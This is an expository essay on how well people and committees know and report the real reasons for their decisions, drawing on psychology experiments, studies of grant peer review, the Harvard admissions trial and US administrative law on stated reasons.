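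The participants were right about what affected their ratings of intelligence, where everyone knows credentials should count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three ratings the participants were wrong, and the observers made nearly the same mistakes. Each correlation covers only five factors, so the low ones are imprecise, and all are based on group averages. But the close match with the observers on all four ratings is hard to explain if the participants were using information that only they had.

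People also cite causes that had no effect. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved readers were, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the emotional impact.

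These results count less against individual explanations than against explanations in general. In a third study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the intended answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason, and said things like "My mother uses Tide". But half of the students who gave the intended answer would presumably have given it anyway, so for many of them, reasons like this may well have been the real cause. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study. They also say that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. This biased the selection less than one might fear, because the researchers' own predictions about what would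 influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Was position the real cause?

One objection to the stocking experiment is that the shoppers were telling the truth. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, credit this argument to Smith and Miller (1978). Shoppers usually look at a row of goods from left to right, and Wilson and Nisbett later confirmed that these shoppers did. Suppose each shopper compared every pair with the one before and preferred the new pair if it was no worse. Since the four pairs were identical, she would always choose the last one. Position would then matter only because it set the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said she was judging quality would be describing what she did. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday.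 It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

This is a good defence of the shoppers' honesty, but their explanations are still incomplete. Even if they followed the rule, moving a pair from the left end to the right would have made people more likely to choose it, so position passes the counterfactual test and a causal account of the choice has to include it. A shopkeeper who relied on what the shoppers said would wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter where the stock goes. The rule is also only a guess because, as Newell and Shanks point out, Nisbett and Wilson never asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs one after another.

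*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-reading of the case, takes the defence further by arguing that sceptics have tested people on the wrong thing. It holds that introspection is awareness of the process of deciding, not of the causes of that process, so failing to notice an effect of position is no more a failure of introspection than failing to notice one's blood pressure. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or remembering afterwards. These arguments may vindicate introspection, but they also make it less useful for checking explanations, because a grant panel member could be fully aware of her own deliberation and still be unable to say whether the applicant's university changed her vote.

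Alternatively, the shoppers may have suspected the truth but not wanted to say it. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, which are clues in an experiment about how the researcher expects people to behave. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some participants may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. That seems more likely for the direct question than for the open one, since a shopper asked only for her reasons has nothing to hide if she has no idea that position matters.

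Later studies have also challenged the comparison with observers. Newell and Shanks cite several in which people explained their own behaviour better than observers could. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) say they think this research ended in a stalemate because nobody could separate all the possible influences on what people report. They wanted explanations that were certain to be wrong, so that they could compare them with ordinary ones.

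### Reasons for choices people never made

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two other researchers showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then asked participants to explain some of their choices. On certain trials, they first used a card trick to swap the photographs, so that participants were shown the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers call this failure choice blindness.

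In a follow-up, 80 participants had four seconds to choose from each of 15 pairs. Three of each person's choices were swapped, and participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they usually had no difficulty explaining the choice they hadn't made. One said that the woman "reminds me of a friend". Another said "I like big eyes", and a third said this choice had been easier because the woman looked more alive.

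An explanation of a swapped choice can't describe what produced the choice, unless the feature it cites belongs to both faces. Johansson and colleagues expected such explanations to be vaguer, less emotional and less certain than explanations of real choices. In their first experiment, independent raters found no difference on any of these measures. In the follow-up, the researchers encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers made the false explanations easier to detect. Computer analyses of word frequency and meaning in 163 explanations of swapped choices and 228 of real ones still found very few differences.

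A confabulated explanation can sound just like an ordinary one, so an interviewer can't tell them apart by how fluent or confident the speaker is. The experiment doesn't establish that people also make up the reasons for their real choices. Someone who has forgotten which of two strangers' faces she picked four seconds earlier may describe the one in front of her, even if she understood her reasons well when she chose.

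Some evidence suggests that people can recover more about their choices than they first report. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the card trick, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this help, they detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through specific mental acts. The result shows that participants could still remember their choices. It is weaker evidence that they knew their reasons, because someone can remember which face she chose, and even what she looked at first, without knowing which feature decided her choice.

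### How well people know their own weights

Morris and colleagues tested people on influences in plain view, unlike the experiments using stockings and card tricks, where people had no reason to look for the influence. They fitted weights to people's 100 choices between homes or films and compared them with the weights those people reported afterwards. The five studies had 1,144 participants from the United States, including 723 who made choices and 421 who acted as observers.

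Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the details. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to report on it. In the film study, participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked, which gave them a reason to choose carefully. After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each of the three shortcuts the researchers had modelled.

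| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Expected from guessing the method | 17% | 17% | 17% |

These results are much better than Nisbett and Wilson's work would suggest, and they aren't due only to people knowing which attributes they had ignored. For just the three attributes each person had rated highest, the average correlation was still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though it dropped to 0.42 for films.

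People knew less about their method. They identified it correctly two to three times as often as the one time in six expected from guessing, but more than half still got some part of it wrong. A person can apparently know that she cared most about the size of a home without knowing whether she compared the exact sizes or only noticed which home was bigger. For a rejected grant applicant, that difference could determine whether a small budget cut would help.

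Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. The average prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right. The field was therefore too pessimistic about people's knowledge of their own weights, at least in a task like this one.

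To find out where the accuracy came from, the researchers showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer for working out that person's weights and method. This is a tougher comparison than Nisbett and Bellows's, whose observers saw only an outline of the situation. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for the participants. The observers were also less likely to identify the method correctly.

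So the choosers had some information that their choices didn't reveal. Morris and colleagues think it probably came from introspection, but it could have come from the choosers' knowledge of their own tastes. Someone who has always hated small homes can report a heavy weight on size without having noticed how she made the decision. The researchers doubt that this explains everything, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested a more direct check, asking people for their weights before they see any options. If those weights predict the choices as well as the later reports do, the later reports can be explained without introspection.

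For someone who only wants to know whether an explanation is right, it makes little difference whether it came from introspection or from long familiarity with one's own tastes. The study's design is a more serious limit. The task presented every attribute in a table, and the questionnaire listed the same attributes. Few people have much reason to hide how they feel about kitchens and traffic. The researchers also shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two options, so a habit of favouring the home on the left would have shown up only as noise. A participant could have had the same weakness that Nisbett and Wilson found in shoppers and still scored close to 1. Morris and colleagues suggest combining the two lines of research in a study that uses subtle visual cues to shift people's choices and tests whether people can report the shift.

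Even for factors people can plainly see, accuracy seems to vary a lot with the task. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people choose between imaginary high schools described by features such as graduation rates, test results and ratings from parents. Across four studies, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents' stated weights were no more accurate than other people's. The stated weights would have predicted a different choice from the fitted weights in 16% to 21% of cases.

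Some of the gap is measurement error. Each person made only 14 choices, so Cash and Oppenheimer ran the same procedure on simulated people who followed their stated weights perfectly. In the first study, the simulated people reached an average correlation of 0.79, while the real ones reached 0.52, well short of what the method could have detected. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Morris and colleagues, because the two papers measured accuracy differently. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, to see whether those who said they cared most about it actually did. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person's stated weights for nine attributes were in roughly the right proportions. Someone could do well on that second measure just because nearly everyone cares more about certain attributes than others.

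### Experts at work

Early evidence suggested that professionals describe their own judgements poorly, even when they make the same kind of judgement repeatedly. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 experiment by Slovic and colleagues in which 13 stockbrokers assessed stocks using eight pieces of information. The weights the stockbrokers said they gave each piece had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgements. Experts in such studies tend to overstate how much they use minor factors and understate how much they rely on the main ones.

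Newell and Shanks suspect that the way researchers ask the question causes part of the problem. A doctor asked "How important is blood pressure?" may answer about its importance in medicine rather than in her own decisions. Or she may treat high blood pressure and excess weight as interchangeable signs of the same risk, since patients with one often have the other. If the researcher invents patients in whom the two are unrelated, the doctor may rely on one for some patients and the other for the rest. She will then truthfully call both very important, but the regression will give each a moderate weight.

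Experts are better at recognising their own policy than at putting numbers on it. Harries and colleagues (2000) went back to family doctors ten months after a policy-capturing study of their prescribing. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the three that looked most familiar. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, against 25% by chance. This is real self-knowledge, since nobody had shown them these weights before, but about half the doctors missed their own chart.

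Interviews can help too. Ikomi and Guion (2000) used structured interviews to ask 19 flight instructors how they made their judgements, and the policies that 12 of them described predicted those judgements better than the fitted weights did. That result is unusual. In two earlier studies by Reilly and Doherty, the fitted weights predicted new judgements better than the stated weights did for almost every participant, even though the participants could recognise their own policies.

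All of these studies compare experts' reports with factors that the researchers had already listed. Ludwig and Mullainathan's *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024) looks for factors that nobody has listed. The two economists trained an algorithm to predict, from a defendant's mug shot alone, whether a judge would jail the defendant before trial. Its predictions accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. To find out what the algorithm was using, they had people compare artificial faces that it scored differently and describe what had changed. The descriptions pointed to two features, a well-groomed look and a heavier face, and judges were less likely to jail defendants with either one. Neither lay people nor experts already knew that these features mattered.

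A judge who explains a decision by the charge and the criminal record may therefore be giving real causes but leaving out another, the defendant's face. But the mug shots don't prove that the face itself influenced the judge. A well-groomed defendant may also have a settled home or a supportive family, and the judge may have learned about these in court. Being sure would require an experiment that changed only the defendant's appearance.

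### When people are right about their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that people will explain themselves accurately when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes around. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, for example, the victim will correctly explain why he dislikes the stranger. The theory also predicts that people will be especially bad at noticing the effects of order and of contrast with whatever came just before, because these seem too trivial to affect a serious judgement. They will also overlook things that didn't happen, such as a friendly greeting they didn't receive. A member of the grant panel can probably say whether methods counted for more with her than budgets, but she is much less likely to know that an application suffered because she read it straight after a brilliant one.

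People's explanations of their choices should become less accurate with delay, because people forget what information they had and fall back on stock explanations. It is therefore better to ask early. In an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues (2006), which Newell and Shanks review, people learned to predict an outcome from several clues and, after every prediction, rated how much they had relied on each clue. These ratings agreed well with the weights for each clue estimated from their predictions. In a further experiment, giving the ratings didn't affect how accurate the predictions were, so the questions probably hadn't changed how people made them.

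Clear rules and regular feedback also help people explain their choices accurately. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers to be reasonably accurate about how they weigh the parts of an application, and car mechanics about how they diagnose a fault. But they thought such people were mostly reciting rules they had learned. If so, their explanations will be accurate unless they depart from the rules without noticing. For example, a panel that unknowingly waives its budget limit for old universities could sincerely cite the limit when asked how it decides.

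It is hard to tell from the outside who has good self-knowledge. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, participants ranged from almost perfectly accurate to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would do well. Those traits included reasoning ability, attention and how much insight people believed they had into themselves. A panel member known for being thoughtful and self-aware may still be wrong about why she voted as she did.

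Morris and colleagues also warn that their results may not carry over to choices about other people. Someone may prefer not to know that an applicant's race or accent affected her decision, or may know and not say so, so asking her is a poor way to find out whether it did.

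## Can a committee's reasons be checked?

The foundation's panel could send an inaccurate letter even if all nine members knew exactly why they voted as they did. Somebody has to combine their nine explanations into one, which can introduce errors even if nobody lies or confabulates.

Suppose the seven members who voted against the £480,000 application each had one objection. Three thought the budget was too high, two thought the methods were weak, and two thought the applicant's track record was thin. The secretary writes, "The panel considered the budget too high." This is false as a report of the panel's opinion, since six of the nine members had no objection to the budget. But the budget did cause the rejection. With a lower budget, three members would have switched and the application would have won five votes to four. Better methods would have changed only two votes, and the application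 would still have lost five to four.

### When majorities contradict each other

Sometimes no set of reasons with majority support fits the outcome. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox, also known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three panel members agree that the foundation should fund a project only if it is good and feasible.

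| | Is it good? | Is it feasible? | Fund it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel votes two to one that the project is good, two to one that it is feasible, and two to one to reject it. These majority answers are inconsistent, even though each member's own answers are consistent.

The secretary now has to write to the applicant. Two of the three members would disagree with a letter saying the project wasn't feasible, and two would disagree with one saying it wasn't good enough. Yet both letters would pass a counterfactual test, because Ben would have voted to fund the project if the plan had convinced him it was feasible, and Carol would have done so if she had thought better of the idea. A majority believes the project failed at least one criterion, but a letter saying only this would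 give the applicant nothing to dispute or fix. The most accurate letter would report each member's verdicts and add that winning over either Ben or Carol would have been enough to get the project funded.

A record test could also mislead an investigator here. If the minutes show that the panel voted two to one that the project was feasible, and a letter says that it wasn't, she may well suspect a pretext. But the secretary may only have picked one of the two objections that decided the matter.

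This paradox can arise fairly often. Suppose each of the three members independently has a 60% chance of accepting each criterion. A member then accepts both 36% of the time, only the first 24% of the time, and only the second 24% of the time. The members can hold the three sets of answers in the table in six ways, so the chance of the paradox is 6 × 0.36 × 0.24 × 0.24, or about one in eight. In a very large panel it would be almost certain, because about 60% of members would accept each criterion but only about 36% would vote to fund. Real members don't judge independently, and if those who think a project is good also tend to think it is feasible, the paradox will be rarer.

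*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2001) proves that changing how votes are counted won't solve the problem in general. No procedure can always produce consistent collective judgements if it must also work for any combination of consistent individual views, give every member the same influence, and settle every question by applying the same rule to the members' answers to that question. A panel that wants its reasons to fit its decisions therefore has to give up one of these conditions.

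The panel could avoid a mismatch between its reasons and its decision by voting only on the criteria and letting those votes determine the outcome. Anna, Ben and Carol would then fund the project, and the majority's reasons would support that decision. But if there were three criteria and each member thought the project failed a different one, every criterion would pass by two votes to one, and the foundation would fund a project that all three members would have rejected. Alternatively, the chair could decide what the reasons were, which would make them consistent, but they would be the chair's reasons rather than the panel's.

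Mongin (2012) argues that the doctrinal paradox and the discursive dilemma are separate problems. In the doctrinal paradox, the rule linking the criteria to the outcome comes from outside, and two reasonable ways of counting give different results. In the discursive dilemma, the members also judge whether to accept the rule, and the panel's combined judgements contradict each other. A foundation that sets the rule can deal with the doctrinal version by announcing in advance which way of counting it will use.

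If it doesn't, a chair who knows what Anna, Ben and Carol think can get the project funded by calling votes on the criteria, or rejected by calling a single vote on the outcome. The chair's choice is then a but-for cause of the decision, but the letter is unlikely to mention it.

### Criteria that shift to fit the candidate

So far the members have known what they were looking for. In practice, people often decide how much each criterion matters while looking at the candidates, and their preference for a candidate can affect that decision.

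In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004), participants played the manager of a construction company hiring for a senior job. One leading candidate had more education and the other more experience. Some participants saw only the candidates' initials, while the rest saw names showing that one was a man and the other a woman. After choosing, participants wrote down what had mattered most.

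| | Chose the better-educated candidate | Ranked education above experience |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initials only | 76% | 48% |
| Better-educated candidate was a man | 75% | 50% |
| Better-educated candidate was a woman | 43% | 22% |

Anyone who chose the man and cited his experience gave a respectable reason. Some of them would have given the same reason whoever had the experience and others wouldn't have, but an individual's answer doesn't show which is true of that person. Only a comparison of the groups reveals the bias.

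The participants might have chosen first and then looked for a reason. To test this, Norton and colleagues ran a study of college admissions in which participants didn't choose an applicant. They saw two sample applications, one from a Black applicant and one from a white applicant, and then ranked the criteria for admission in general. One applicant had better grades and the other had taken more advanced courses. When the Black applicant had the better grades, 77% of participants ranked grades above advanced courses, compared with 63% when the white applicant had them. The shift favoured the Black applicant, as it had in an earlier study where students did choose, so people's criteria can shift without hostility towards a group.

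Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) likewise concluded in *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* that such justifications arise naturally as people evaluate candidates and are not just a strategy for defending a choice afterwards. So even a score sheet that a member fills in before the vote may reflect criteria she has already adjusted to suit the applicant she prefers.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested a possible remedy in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Participants judged applicants for police chief who were either streetwise or well educated. They rated education as more important when a man had it (8.27 on an 11-point scale) than when he didn't (7.07), and even rated being family-oriented as more important when the man was. But they did not see the men and women as having different strengths. In a further experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to commit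 to their criteria before learning the applicants' gender.

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the police chief study with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science* (2020) and did not reproduce the original result. They found no overall shift in criteria towards either gender. Male evaluators slightly favoured the women, and people who saw themselves as especially objective adjusted their criteria in the women's favour, the reverse of the 2005 pattern. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected male evaluators to discriminate against women. Participants who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favour women, so some of them may have guessed the purpose and tried not to look sexist. If so, laboratory studies of this kind are a poor guide to how people behave outside them.

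This replication did not repeat the experiment in which people committed to criteria first. The best later evidence on that remedy comes from a different subject. Tierney and colleagues report an experiment by Charles Ebersole (2019) in which people read about studies that compared day care with care at home, used different methods and reached different conclusions. People tended to approve of whichever method had supported what they already believed. This bias disappeared when they had to say which method was better before seeing any results.

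People can still apply fixed criteria unevenly. Axt, Nguyen and Nosek, in *The Judgment Bias Task* (2018), gave participants four scores for each of 64 applicants to an honour society, told them to weigh the scores equally, and asked them to accept about half. The four scores added up to 14 for half of the applicants and 13 for the other half, and the researchers attached photographs at random. Participants were more lenient towards attractive applicants. In some of the nine studies, which had more than 9,000 participants in total, this kind of favouritism appeared even among people who believed they had treated everyone equally.

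The task improves on the hiring experiments because it has right answers and collects many decisions from each person. Of the 68 studies of bias that Axt and colleagues found in four leading journals from 2015, 47 relied on a single judgement from each participant. Someone who picks one experienced man over one educated woman may simply value experience. With 64 decisions from the same person, an investigator can estimate that person's bias as well as the group's.

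Even across many decisions, false reasons can go undetected if the decider is watching the overall pattern. In *Colorblindness and Diversity*, Norton, Vandello and colleagues (2007) had people make several selections between candidates of different races. White participants who wanted to appear colour-blind preferred to pick a racially mixed set, regardless of the candidates' qualifications. An auditor who looked only for a racial gap in the selections would find none, but the reasons given for each choice could be false.

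So it is worthwhile for the foundation to publish its criteria and weights before the applications arrive. Doing so removes one way for a preference to influence the decision and gives an investigator something to compare the scores with. She would still need to check the scores themselves.

### Different panels, same applications

If a second panel with the same criteria would have funded the application, the choice of panel partly caused the rejection. Several research teams have tried to measure how much the choice of panel affects funding decisions.

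Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers assess 150 applications to the US National Science Foundation, half of which it had funded. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, compared with half if the decisions had been made by tossing a coin. They concluded that an application's fate depended about half on the merits of the application and the applicant, and half on the luck of which reviewers it got.

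In *Funding Grant Proposals for Scientific Research*, Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011) estimated the role of luck without any new reviews. They took panel members' scores for 2,705 applications to Australia's main funder of medical research and repeatedly redrew them at random to simulate slightly different panels. Only 9% of the applications won funding every time, 61% never did, and 29% sometimes did. Of the applications that had actually won funding, 59% were in this last group.

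Discussion reduces these differences within a panel, but it can increase them between panels. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) found this in *Your Comments Are Meaner Than Your Score*, for which they set up four panels of experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and gave them the same applications. So a unanimous panel is weaker evidence about an application than it seems, because its members may have persuaded each other of something that another panel would have rejected after discussion.

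*Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) compared the scores and written comments of 43 reviewers on 25 applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer, on average, than two scores for different applications. The reviewers also differed in how they turned comments into scores, so the same number of strengths and weaknesses could lead to quite different ratings. An applicant who received only the comments would have had trouble working out how close she came to being funded.

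That result probably overstates the problem. All 25 applications eventually won funding, so they were all fairly good, and it is harder to agree on how to rank applications of similar quality. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) showed that agreement among reviewers can fall to zero when only the best applications are considered, even if the same reviewers agree reasonably well across the full range. But funders make their difficult decisions near the top of the range, and applicants most want those decisions explained.

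Disagreement between panels doesn't show that any panel's reasons are false. One panel may have rejected an application because it cared about cost, another may have funded it because it cared about originality, and both may describe this accurately. But because panels differ, an applicant who fixes everything criticized in the rejection letter and resubmits to different people may find that they object to something else.

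### Do the criterion scores explain the final score?

NIH reviewers have long scored applications on separate criteria and given an overall score, which they don't have to calculate from the others. This allows policy capturing on a large scale. Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 123,700 applications in *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score*. The score for approach, meaning the research plan and methods, was the best predictor of both the overall score and funding. Significance came next, and the other three criteria (innovation, the investigators and their environment) were weaker predictors.

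When the NIH gives a proposal's approach as the reason for rejecting it, it is naming the criterion that usually counts most. But the same reviewer gives the criterion scores and the overall score at about the same time, so they could also match closely because she chose the overall score first and then picked criterion scores to fit it.

The hiring experiments raise the more specific worry that reviewers might weight the criteria differently for different applicants. Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) checked this in *NIH Peer Review*, using applications from Black and white scientists. Black applicants received worse overall scores on average. The researchers found little evidence that reviewers combined the criterion scores differently by race, and the gap in criterion scores fully accounted for the gap in overall scores.

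This is evidence against shifting weights, at least in these preliminary reviews, but it doesn't explain why the criterion scores differed. The applications may have differed in ways the reviewers were right to notice, or the reviewers may have scored similar work differently. If they scored similar work differently, an analysis that adjusts for the criterion scores will hide the bias in their decisions.

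### The Harvard admissions trial

The same problem was central to the most detailed statistical examination of any committee's decisions. In 2014, the group Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, alleging among other things that it discriminated against Asian American applicants. The case went to trial in 2018. Harvard had to hand over data on more than 150,000 applicants from six admissions cycles, and each side hired a prominent economist to analyse it.

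Harvard's admissions staff gave each applicant academic, extracurricular, athletic, personal and overall ratings. A committee of about 40 people then voted on whom to admit. The personal rating covered traits such as kindness, courage and leadership, which staff inferred from essays, recommendation letters and interviews. On average, Asian American applicants had stronger academic ratings than white applicants but weaker personal ratings.

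Peter Arcidiacono, the plaintiffs' expert, left the personal rating out of his preferred model. He argued that race influenced the rating itself, so adjusting for it would hide part of the discrimination. He also left out recruited athletes, the children of alumni and staff, and applicants on the dean's special list, because Harvard treated them so differently. These groups made up about 5% of applicants and around 30% of those admitted. His model showed a clear penalty for Asian Americans.

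David Card, Harvard's expert, included the personal rating in his model because it contained information that the committee used and no other variable captured. He also included the special groups, since they competed for the same places, and modelled each year separately because applicants compete only with others in the same year. He found no statistically significant effect of being Asian American on admission.

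A smaller example shows how two competent analysts can disagree like this. Suppose the foundation receives 1,000 applications from old universities and 1,000 from new ones, and the two groups have similar budgets, methods and track records. The panel scores each applicant for "promise".

| | Old universities | New universities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High promise score | 500 | 300 |
| Low promise score | 500 | 700 |
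| Funded, of those with a high score (40%) | 200 | 120 |
| Funded, of those with a low score (10%) | 50 | 70 |
| Total funded | 250 (25%) | 190 (19%) |

An analyst can correctly find either that applicants from new universities are 6 percentage points less likely to win or that there is no difference, depending on whether the analysis includes the promise score. The difference disappears when the score is included because applicants with the same score are equally likely to win wherever they work.

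If the panel scored promise fairly, from reference letters that the analysts never saw, there is no bias and the model that includes the score is correct. If the panel marked people down for working at a new university, the bias is the full 6 points. The bias could also be somewhere in between. Suppose a fair reading of the letters would have given 400 of the new applicants a high score. The panel would then have funded 160 + 60 = 220 of them, or 22%, so the bias is 3 points and neither model gives that figure. The 2,000 rows of data are identical in all these cases, and collecting another 20,000 rows like them wouldn't help distinguish between the cases.

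The economists disagreed about more than the personal rating. In a later article, *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (2022), Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom estimated that Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate without the penalty against them. Including the personal rating reduced that penalty by less than half, so the choice of which applicants to study and which other variables to include also mattered. There was a reasonable argument for each choice, and together the choices determined the answer.

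In 2019, the trial judge, Allison Burroughs, found that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans. She accepted that they received lower personal ratings than the other variables could explain. She thought the gap could reflect differences in the recommendation letters or other information missing from the data, and didn't rule out some unconscious bias by the staff. She considered admissions models with and without the rating defensible, but gave more weight to those that included it. She thought the statistics might show what had happened but not why. She also found no persuasive evidence of hostility towards Asian Americans in the documents or the testimony of admissions staff.

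An appeals court upheld her decision. The Supreme Court reversed it in 2023, but it ruled on whether universities may consider race in admissions as Harvard did, so it didn't settle which economist had the better model.

The statistics let both sides agree on how much the personal ratings differed by race. If Harvard had claimed that academic ratings alone decided who got in, the data would have easily refuted it. But while a regression can show that a stated set of factors doesn't account for the decisions, it can't show whether a subjective score reflects a real quality or a bias, because that depends on how the staff arrived at the score.

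### Testing the score itself

Checking a committee's reasons takes a counterfactual test. *Little Race or Gender Bias in an Experiment of Initial Review of NIH R01 Grant Proposals* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes one such test on NIH reviewers. The researchers made versions of 48 real applications with names suggesting a Black or white man or woman, and 412 scientists reviewed three applications each. The names made little or no difference to the scores, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a very small effect.

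This makes it less likely that the racial gap in NIH criterion scores comes from reviewers reacting to applicants' names. They could still be reacting to something correlated with race, such as the applicant's university or research topic, which the experiment didn't vary. The reviewers also knew that their scores wouldn't decide anyone's funding, and they worked alone, without the discussion that makes panels disagree with one another. Testing the effect of discussion would mean convening many panels and giving each only one version of an application. A panel of nine who had discussed the application would then count as a single observation for it, so the test would need far more than 412 scientists to be as precise.

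## When does the law require stated reasons to be the real ones?

A court can order a public body to hand over documents or make its officials answer questions under oath. Whether it will depends on the legal rule at issue. Under some rules, a decision stands if the stated reason is good enough, even if officials had other reasons for it. Other rules make a good reason no defence if a forbidden one produced the decision.

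In *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the US Supreme Court applied a rule about causes to an Ohio school board that had declined to renew the contract of a teacher, Fred Doyle. The board cited his call to a radio station about a dress code for teachers, and obscene gestures he had made at students. The Constitution protected the call but not the gestures. The Court held that Doyle had to show that the call helped motivate the board, and that the board could still win by showing it would have let him go anyway. This is a version of the but-for test, and it has the same weakness. If the gestures alone would have been enough, the board wins, even if the call alone would also have been enough.

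### The reasons an agency gave at the time

Most challenges to US government decisions start from the rule that an agency must defend a decision in court with the reasons it gave at the time.

The rule that US courts judge an agency's decision by the grounds it relied on at the time comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, and said that earlier court rulings on managers' duties required this. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not require it. The Court also refused to uphold the SEC's decision on other grounds, because the SEC had not relied on them when it made the decision.

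Suppose the research foundation were a US agency, and it had rejected an application because a clerk mistyped the budget. Its lawyers couldn't save the decision by telling the judge that the applicant's methods were also weak. Congress gives agencies the authority to make such choices, so a judge who accepted the lawyers' reason would be upholding a decision the agency never made. Holding the agency to its stated reason also lets the applicant know what she has to argue against.

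But *Chenery* only requires an agency to give its reasons when it acts, and doesn't ensure that they are the real ones. The SEC later reissued the same order with new reasons, which it wrote years after first reaching that outcome, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1947.

### Why judges rarely question officials

In the 1930s, the US Secretary of Agriculture set the fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agents sued, and a lower court let their lawyers question him at length about how he had decided, including how much of the record he had studied and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said the lower court should not have allowed this questioning. Courts don't make judges testify about how they reached their decisions, and the Court thought officials who make similar decisions should have the same protection.

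There are practical arguments for this too. Agencies make a huge number of decisions, and staff who expect lawyers to question them may stop writing candid advice. Testimony under oath also does little to prevent confabulation.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) set out when judges can question officials about the reasons for a decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a park in Memphis, which the law allowed only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. He made no formal findings, and his department offered sworn statements explaining the decision only after residents sued. The Supreme Court dismissed these as after-the-fact explanations. It sent the case back for review on the full administrative record, meaning the documents the secretary had before him when he decided, and said the lower court could question officials if necessary.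 But if an agency explained its decision at the time, challengers must first make a strong showing of bad faith.

This is difficult for challengers, because the best evidence of bad faith is usually in the files they are asking to see. The agency also compiles the administrative record itself, so the record won't include reasons that nobody wrote down or that the agency left out.

### The census citizenship question

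The best-known case in which challengers overcame this obstacle is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. He said the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

Internal documents showed, however, that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The Department of Justice made its request only after Ross's department had approached it. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge had ordered evidence from outside the record too early, but that the documents the government added when it completed the record largely justified the order.

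In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court agreed that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross could reasonably have chosen, on the evidence before him, to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. But it sent the decision back, by five votes to four, because his explanation that the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act seemed "contrived". The government then dropped the question.

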